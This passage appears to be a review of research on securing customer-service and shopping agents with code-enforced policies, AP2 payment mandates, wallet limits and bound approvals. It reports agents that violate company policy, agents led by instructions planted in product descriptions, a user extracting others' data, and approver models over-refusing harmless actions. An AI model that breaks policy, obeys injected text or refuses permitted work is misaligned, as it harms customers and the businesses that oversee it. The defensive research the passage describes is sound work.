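Enforcing company policy in code is useful with honest customers as well as dishonest ones, because agents often break policy without any attack. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) re-examined benchmark runs in which airline and retail agents served simulated customers. It found at least one policy violation in 123 of 164 runs with GLM-4.7-Flash and in 151 of 163 with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The benchmark's scoring does not establish whether an agent followed every policy, so an agent can score highly despite such violations.

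Most experiments with compiled policies use τ²-bench, the successor to the benchmark that Nakash and colleagues adapted for their attacks on an airline agent. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), some τ²-bench tasks require the agent to refuse a request and others to carry one out correctly. The airline's policy document warns twice that the booking system does not check the cancellation rules. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) adds the missing check to the single piece of code through which every tool call passes. Before a call changes any data, the code compares it with the compiled rules and the current database. If the call breaks a rule, the agent receives an ordinary error message and can try something else.

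*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tests a similar monitor on airline and retail tasks. The monitor refused calls when, for example, the customer was not eligible, had not consented, or had asked for a refund with the wrong details. In runs where it refused at least one call, the agent followed the policy better and completed about as many tasks. On average, running time changed by less than 7% and model cost by less than 4%. Checking a call against a database costs far less than running the model again.

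A check can even help the agent finish its task. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into checks on tool calls. With these checks, an airline agent's success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, because the agent often found a permitted alternative after a refusal. The gain was not statistically significant for single runs, but it was when the agent had to succeed in all of two, three or four runs of the same task, so the checks seem to make the agent more consistent. The retail agent's results did not change significantly.

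*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) suggests why the two domains differ. The benchmark's retail functions already contain 32 input checks, compared with 18 in the airline functions. The retail functions also give an order a final status after certain changes, which blocks further changes. New checks therefore add less in retail. The paper hypothesizes that complicated policies are harder to turn into code, so companies leave more of the enforcement to the agent. If so, checks are hardest to write for the policies that most need them.

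A company can use a log of refused calls to test a new limit before adopting it. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) ran a refund agent on 200 simulated requests, in which the agent proposed 847 actions. The code allowed 423, refused 312 and sent 112 to a person. In a replay of the log with the refund limit raised from $500 to $1,000, the code allowed 89 of the actions it had refused. But the log does not show how many of the refused actions came from honest requests, and a real agent would have acted differently after each approval.

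The simulated customers in τ²-bench do not try to manipulate the agent, so these experiments do not give an attack success rate. To estimate one, an experiment would have to count how many of the successful attacks on the airline agent were requests for something a compiled rule forbids.

### Who writes the rules

In most of these systems, a language model drafts the rules, and either a person or another program reviews them. For *LEANGUARD* (2026), a model used the retail, airline and telecom policies to draft rules in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. People then corrected the drafts, producing 45 rules for 43 tools. The rules cover only the parts of the policies that a check on tool calls can enforce.

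Two of the 45 rules are stricter than the policy they came from, including one on how often a customer may modify an order. *LEANGUARD* separately counts the calls these two rules stop. Without this count, a company might think it had prevented attacks when it had turned away customers who followed the published policy.

Automatically drafted rules contain many errors. After automatic checks, *NOMOS* kept 8 of 69 candidate rules for the airline and 4 of 46 for the retailer. Some defective rules blocked themselves, some set conditions that no call could meet, and others required a confirmation before the agent could look something up. Without the checks, most of the rules in use would have been defective. These errors mainly harm honest customers. A missing rule is harder to find, because nothing fails until somebody exploits the gap.

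The code that applies the rules can also have bugs. *Intent-Driven Computing* compared its running code with a formal specification on more than 70,000 random inputs and, early in the process, found a bug that ordinary tests had missed.

Other errors begin in the written policy. For example, a policy that lets a customer change an order once may not make clear whether a customer who has swapped an item can still cancel. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* found gaps of this kind in the retail policy, but the retail functions happened to block the disputed steps, so the agent never had to interpret the policy on those points. Anyone who turns a policy into code has to choose one reading, and the people responsible for the policy should make that choice, not the programmer or the model that drafts the code.

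### Why open-ended requests are harder

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* classes data-independent tasks as easy to constrain. A task is data-independent if at least one fixed sequence of actions would complete it whatever data the records contain, so an agent can choose its actions in advance. Sending Ines her order history is data-independent because the same lookup and export work whatever she has bought.

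If no single sequence works for all data, the agent has to read something before it knows what to do. This was true of 7 of the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo but only 2 of the 40 office tasks. It is also true of many support requests. When Ines writes that her lamp arrived damaged and asks what the retailer can do, the right action depends on the order record, the stock and her answers to further questions. CaMeL would have to write a program that covers all these possibilities. Progent's initial rules would be either too narrow, so somebody would have to approve an expansion, or broad enough to allow both credits and replacements.

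FIDES offers a partial solution that its tests did not cover. The isolated model can be limited to answering yes or no, or to choosing from a short list. The retailer could have it read the courier note and return only "damaged", "late" or "no problem". A hostile note could still cause a wrong answer, and so perhaps an undeserved credit of up to a fifth of the price, but it could not supply an email address or an amount. This works for complaints the retailer has foreseen. A complaint that fits none of the categories needs either a member of staff or a model that reads the full text, with the risks that brings.

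## Payment mandates, wallet limits and customer confirmation

Rules compiled from a company's policy express what the company allows, but when an agent shops with a customer's money, the customer should set the limits. The shop and the bank that receive the agent's order need to know those limits, but neither saw the customer's conversation with the agent. They can use ordinary code to check the order against a mandate, a signed record of what the customer has authorised the agent to buy or pay.

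Google published a design for such mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. It released version 0.2 in April 2026 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes open standards for authentication (Google, *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*).

### One purchase through AP2

Suppose Ines asks a shopping agent for a kettle that costs at most $50, including delivery, and stays online to approve the purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles, and one company may fill several of them.

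1. The shopping agent searches for kettles and puts together a cart at one shop, with a kettle at $42 and delivery at $5.
2. The shop signs the checkout, which records the items and the $47 total. Its signature commits it to fulfilling that order.
3. The agent asks the credential provider, the company that supplies Ines's payment details, which payment methods she can use. It then drafts a checkout mandate, which authorises the purchase of this cart, and a payment mandate, which authorises a payment of $47 for it.
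4. A trusted surface shows Ines the cart, the total and the card. This is a screen that ordinary code controls, with no language model involved. Ines approves with her fingerprint, and the trusted surface starts the signing of both mandates.
5. The credential provider verifies the payment mandate and issues a payment credential that works only for this checkout.
6. The shop compares the checkout mandate with the checkout it signed. Its payment processor confirms that the credential belongs to this checkout and takes the $47.
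7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts. Anyone who settles a later dispute can compare these with the mandates.

Both mandates contain a hash of the checkout that the shop signed. The hash is a short string that changes if any part of the checkout changes. If someone raises the price to $74 after Ines has approved, the altered checkout has a different hash and verification fails. For the same reason, an attacker who steals her payment mandate can't use it to pay for a different cart. An AI agent may handle the shop's side of the conversation, but AP2 requires the verification to run in ordinary code.

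Ines could instead tell the agent to buy the kettle when the price falls below $40, and leave. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives a similar example with shoes. To allow this, she signs an open mandate, which contains limits such as a maximum price and a list of permitted payees. It also contains the agent's public key, so no other agent can use it. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs a closed mandate for that cart with its own key. The shop and the credential provider verify both signatures and check that the purchase is within Ines's limits. A shop that is unsure what she wants can require her to come back and confirm.

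If Ines was present, the signatures show that she approved this cart at this price, provided that the trusted surface displayed it accurately. AP2 also lets a trusted agent provider hold the signing key, and the shop then relies on that company's assurance that she approved. If Ines was away, the signatures show only that the purchase fell within the limits she signed. They don't show in either case that the kettle suited her, that the shop described it accurately or that the limits match what she told the agent. AP2 has no mandate for refunds or exports, so the retailer's support agent still needs its own checks.

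Mandates are most useful when somebody disputes a payment. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that dispute processes need to establish what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. Today, card companies don't routinely share information about what the user authorised. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is developing a way for them to do so.

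### What the signatures leave out

Two research groups have examined what can go wrong before Ines sees anything to approve. For *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping system on the first version of AP2, using invented data and four agents that all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each trial began with a request for outdoor basketball shoes. When they planted instructions in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all 10 trials. In six trials, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's preferences. In the other four, the product partly matched the request, so the planted text's effect is harder to judge.

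The mandates remained valid throughout because nobody altered a signed document. But Debi and colleagues measured rankings, not completed purchases. In their experiment, the user was present and had to approve the cart, and some customers would notice the wrong brand. The same influence would be more dangerous when the customer is away and nobody looks at the cart, which the experiment did not cover.

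In a separate test, the user was the attacker and obtained some of other customers' stored data in 2 of 10 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The system had accepted a claimed identity without verifying it. The signatures did not fail, because AP2's mandates cover purchases and not access to profiles. A lookup restricted to the logged-in account would have blocked the request, and Debi and colleagues likewise recommend enforcing data access rules outside the model.

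Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, published a broader analysis of version 0.2 in August. They assumed that attackers can't forge signatures and looked for other ways in which a harmful payment could go through. They found 48 threats across five ways of arranging the agents and their tools, then scored each threat out of 10. The score is the average of a conventional severity rating and a rating of how far the agent's autonomy, memory and similar properties make the threat worse. They multiplied this average by 0.97 because they had demonstrated the threats only in a laboratory. Hostile text that reaches the agent before signing had a severity rating of 8.3 and an agent rating of 6.5, so its score was

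(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2.

Eight of the 48 threats scored high (7.0 or more) in at least one arrangement. One person assigned the original scores, but when eight other raters scored a sample of the threats, 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same severity band as the original.

The main finding is that AP2 protects a mandate once somebody has signed it, but not the product descriptions, function results and messages between agents that shaped it. A misled agent can therefore draft a mandate that is valid but broader than the customer's request. Aviv and colleagues propose several checks in code. The trusted surface should display the exact maximum amount, state plainly when the mandate does not restrict who can receive the money, and refuse a maximum above the customer's own limit. A shop's text may include a price or a fee, but the agent's software should never raise a limit because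 of that text. A screen that read "up to $50, payable to any shop" would at least give Ines a chance to object to "any shop".

No complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so the researchers built their own and demonstrated all eight high-rated threats on it. This shows that software built to the specification can have these weaknesses, but not that any particular shop's software does. They also wrote a scanner for companies adopting AP2. Depending on the arrangement, it found between half and all of the threats they planted, so a clean result is only weak reassurance.

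Version 0.2 came out four months before this analysis, so it can't be a response to it. The revision added defences against reusing a mandate, a weakness Lan and colleagues had found in the first version. Google does not appear to have replied publicly to Aviv and colleagues, but AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* already accepts their premise. It treats preventing prompt injection as "infeasible" and every agent as a potential attacker.

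There is still disagreement over how much a payment protocol should cover. Aviv and colleagues want mandates tied to the relevant material the agent read beforehand. A signed copy of a product description would help settle a dispute by preserving what the agent read, but the description could still be false. The FIDO Alliance is still working on the standard, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group.

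### A wallet can sign more than the customer approved

In a card purchase, the credential provider restricts the payment to one checkout. When a customer pays in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, the customer's wallet instead signs an object. A smart contract, which is a program on the blockchain, determines what anyone holding that object can do with it. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the object can name the right shop, amount and date and still permit payments that the customer's mandate forbids.

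Suppose Ines subscribes to Lantern, an invented $12-a-month film service, for January, February and March only. Her mandate allows payments to Lantern's address, up to $36 in total, from 1 January to 31 March. The table compares five things her agent might ask the wallet to sign.

| What the wallet signs | Who can receive the money | Largest total | When it can move | Within the mandate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
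| An allowance of $36 for Lantern, with a deadline of 31 March | Anyone Lantern chooses | $36 | Any time until Ines cancels it | No |
| $12 a month to Lantern, with no end date | Lantern | Unlimited | Any time | No |
| One transfer of $36 to Lantern, with no expiry | Lantern | $36 | Any time | No |
| The three monthly payments, each signed twice after an apparent failure | Lantern | $72 | January to March | No |
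| Three transfers of $12 to Lantern, each valid for one month | Lantern | $36 | January to March | Yes |

An allowance lets the named party draw the money and send it anywhere, even though it looks the most convincing because its name, amount and date all match the mandate. The date is only the deadline for Lantern to register the allowance with the token's contract. Once registered, the allowance has no end date. If a thief took over Lantern's key in July, Ines could lose $36 even though her mandate had ended in March.

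You and colleagues state the condition for a safe object in terms of everything its holder could do with it. Let R be the set of addresses that could receive money, A the largest total that could move, and f and l the earliest and latest times at which it could move. The mandate permits the recipients Y, a total of κ, and payments between t₀ and t₁. The wallet should sign only if the token and the network match the mandate and

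R ⊆ Y, A ≤ κ, and [f, l] ⊆ [t₀, t₁].

All three conditions are necessary. If the object doesn't restrict the recipient, the holder can send Ines's money to somebody else. Without a limit on the total, the holder can take more than $36, and without a time limit, the holder can wait until April. When all three conditions hold, Ines has allowed every payment that the object permits, as long as the contracts behave according to the assumptions built into the wallet's checking software.

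A permission for regular payments can allow more than the customer intended. If it allows an amount p in each period, the total is A = p × n, where n is the number of periods that its time window touches. If Ines's three months ran from 15 January to 14 April and the periods were calendar months, the window would touch four of them. She would have authorised 4 × $12 = $48, although she meant to pay $36.

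You et al. tested how well existing checks handle such cases. They generated 2,130 signed objects and ran nearly 63,000 test programs to see which payments each object allowed. Of these objects, 1,680 allowed at least one payment that broke the mandate, and 265 of those passed two common checks, one that compares the displayed details and expiry date with the mandate and one that accepts only approved addresses. Ninety of the 265 let the party named in the object choose the recipient. Most of the rest became valid too early or authorised payments that added up to slightly more than the mandate allowed.

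Simulating the intended payment before signing let through 840 of the 1,680 unsafe objects, because a simulation shows only that payment and not the others the object permits. Another check compares the object with the shop's payment request, which is a poor substitute for the customer's mandate. Of the 780 unsafe objects this check applied to, it accepted 690 when the shop controlled the request and 120 when the request came from the mandate.

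Closure, a checker built by You and colleagues, applies the three conditions. It rejected all 1,680 unsafe objects and accepted all 450 safe ones, typically in a few millionths of a second. The team wrote both the checker and most of the tests, so the tests could miss the same errors as the checker. To reduce this risk, they also used a tool that generates its own test sequences, and it found no forbidden payment in any object that Closure had accepted.

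They then added Closure to a client for x402, an open protocol for paying web services in stablecoins. In one purchase, the buyer had approved 25 USDC, a dollar stablecoin, for a particular shop, and the client had a general limit of 40 USDC. Closure allowed that payment but refused 26 USDC to the same shop and 25 USDC to another recipient, both of which the client's limit would have allowed.

The objects were generated rather than collected from wallets in use, so the figure of 265 does not indicate how often real wallets sign something unsafe. Closure also needs the mandate to specify the address, token and network that the wallet uses, whereas an AP2 mandate may name a merchant and an amount in dollars. Somebody has to maintain a trusted list of merchants' addresses, and a wrong entry would make Closure approve payments to the wrong address.

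### Who can change a wallet's limits

Wallet providers already offer some of these limits. Circle, the company behind USDC, has wallets for AI agents in which the account owner sets a daily spending cap. Changing the cap requires the owner's approval, according to *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026). MetaMask's delegation software offers finer control through contracts that, according to You and colleagues, can restrict the amount, the recipient, the permitted functions, the number of payments and the dates. The account holder signs these restrictions as part of the permission, so the agent can't loosen them unless the account holder signs again. An AP2 open mandate similarly sets a range of amounts and a list of permitted payees, which only a newly approved mandate can widen.

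A daily cap is much looser than a mandate. If Ines gave her agent a wallet with a cap of $12 a day, it could spend 90 × $12 = $1,080 between 1 January and 31 March, thirty times the $36 she meant to pay Lantern. The cap is still useful as a backstop because it applies to every payment from the wallet, including those she didn't anticipate.

A recipient list limits where the money can go only if it applies to the address that finally receives the money. You et al. modelled one of their checks on the guards of Safe, a wallet whose owner can require every transaction to pass a policy. Their check approved allowances that named a listed shop, even though the shop could then send the money anywhere. A strict list also suits some agents better than others. Lantern's address can stay on the list for months, but an agent that searches the whole web for a kettle will keep finding shops that Ines has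 not listed.

A limit protects the customer only if neither the agent nor an attacker can raise it. The loss bound calculated earlier depends on the caps staying fixed, but in the Bankr transfer a stranger may have widened the wallet's rights by sending it a token. Providers can lower a cap or remove a recipient at once, because a mistake there does little harm. Raising a cap or adding a recipient should require the same confirmation as a payment, because it authorises future payments.

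### Tying an approval to what it approves

European payment law offers a model for such confirmations. Under technical standards from 2018, a customer who pays remotely must see the amount and the payee while authenticating, and the approval code must be tied to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) uses this requirement, called dynamic linking, as the template for approving an agent's actions.

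Suppose Ines owes an electrician €180. Her bank's app shows her the amount and the electrician's name, and her approval produces a code tied to both, which is called dynamic linking. If an agent or an attacker later changes the amount to €1,800 or substitutes another payee, the code no longer matches and the bank refuses the transfer. A code that showed only that Ines was present wouldn't identify the payment she had approved. Dynamic linking doesn't verify that she owes the money, though. If a forged bill has persuaded her to pay the wrong person, she will approve that payment and its code will match.

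The amount and payee describe a bank transfer well, but other actions depend on other details. Kodathala and colleagues therefore link the approval to the whole tool call. In their design, code outside the agent's control stores the proposed call, writes an approval card from its arguments and computes a hash of the call. The customer's phone signs a message tied to that hash. The code then executes only the stored call, once, before the approval expires. AP2's mandates do something similar for a purchase when they include the hash of the shop's checkout.

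An export has no amount or payee, so its confirmation should name the records and the destination. Suppose Ines asks the household-goods retailer for her order history. A card that reads "Share your order history?" specifies neither. A better card would state that the retailer will send records of 14 orders, placed between 1 January and 30 November 2026, to the email address on her account, and would show that address. It would also list the fields in the file, which are each order's date, item, price and delivery status.

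The approval can then cover exactly that export. Let E consist of the 14 order numbers, the four fields, the destination and an expiry time. Ines approves the hash H(E), and the export function computes the hash of what it is about to send. If the file contains a fifteenth order or the destination has changed, the hashes differ and the function does not send the file. E should contain the order numbers and not just the dates, because somebody could add a record to that period after she has approved. An exact approval matters more for an export than for most payments, because the retailer cannot recall the file.

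The retailer still needs to check that the orders belong to the customer. Confirmation does not stop a dishonest customer, so the retailer has to base decisions about credits on its own records or leave them to staff.

### Where the confirmation takes place, and who writes it

If the agent can access the confirmation step, a confirmation does not prove that the customer consented. Breckenridge and colleagues show this formally. Their model has a customer, a service such as a bank, and a platform between them, which is the customer's computer and which the agent may control. For a confirmation to be sound, the service must accept an approval that an honest customer gives, and nobody must be able to make it accept one that she did not give.

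Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no protocol can have both properties if the customer can reach the service only through the platform. The service receives only what the platform sends, so it cannot reliably tell the customer's approval from one that the platform produced. The customer therefore needs something trustworthy outside the agent's control, such as a separate phone, a hardware wallet (a small device that stores signing keys) or even a visit to a bank branch.

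Such a device is necessary but not sufficient. Among other requirements, it must be able to prove that it generated the signing key itself. Otherwise the service can't verify that the key belongs to the customer's device rather than to software on the platform. The researchers built a prototype that meets the requirements with ordinary Android phones and iPhones or with a Ledger hardware wallet. The customer approves by pressing a button or using a fingerprint or face scan. Ordinary customers could therefore use this protection, although a shop or bank would have to add support for it.

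They also consider a customer who wants the agent to approve things for her, or who plans to blame the agent later. A stronger version of their definition requires a person's approval even in these cases. That would help a shop in a dispute because the customer could no longer plausibly claim that the agent had acted alone, although it would not prove that she had read what she approved.

Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 current language models from nine vendors to act as approvers for the same proposed actions, shown with two kinds of approval card. The models caught 30% of the attacks when the agent described its own action, and 98% when trusted code wrote the card from the call's actual arguments. The trusted card probably helped because it let the models compare the task with the call itself, whereas the agent's description could be incomplete or false.

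With the trusted card, the models also refused 16% of the harmless near misses, legitimate actions that resemble attacks. Most of these refusals came from a placeholder the researchers had left in the test material, so the rate could be lower in actual use. Most legitimate requests look nothing like an attack, so a company should not use the 16% to estimate how many of them it would lose overall. All 15 models judged the same prepared cases, so the 98% may not hold against someone who adapts an attack to a particular approver.

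The study tested no human approvers. A language model reads every line of the card, but Ines may only glance at hers. The results support having trusted code write the card, whether a model or a person reads it, but they don't show how many attacks a customer would catch.

In the same experiments, a separate device added no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the agent's own machine. This is consistent with Breckenridge and colleagues' proof, which allows for an agent that has taken control of the whole machine. Most of the benefit seems to come from the card, as long as the code that displays the confirmation remains trustworthy. The separate device matters when that code can no longer be trusted, so it is most useful for large transfers, exports and changes to the limits.
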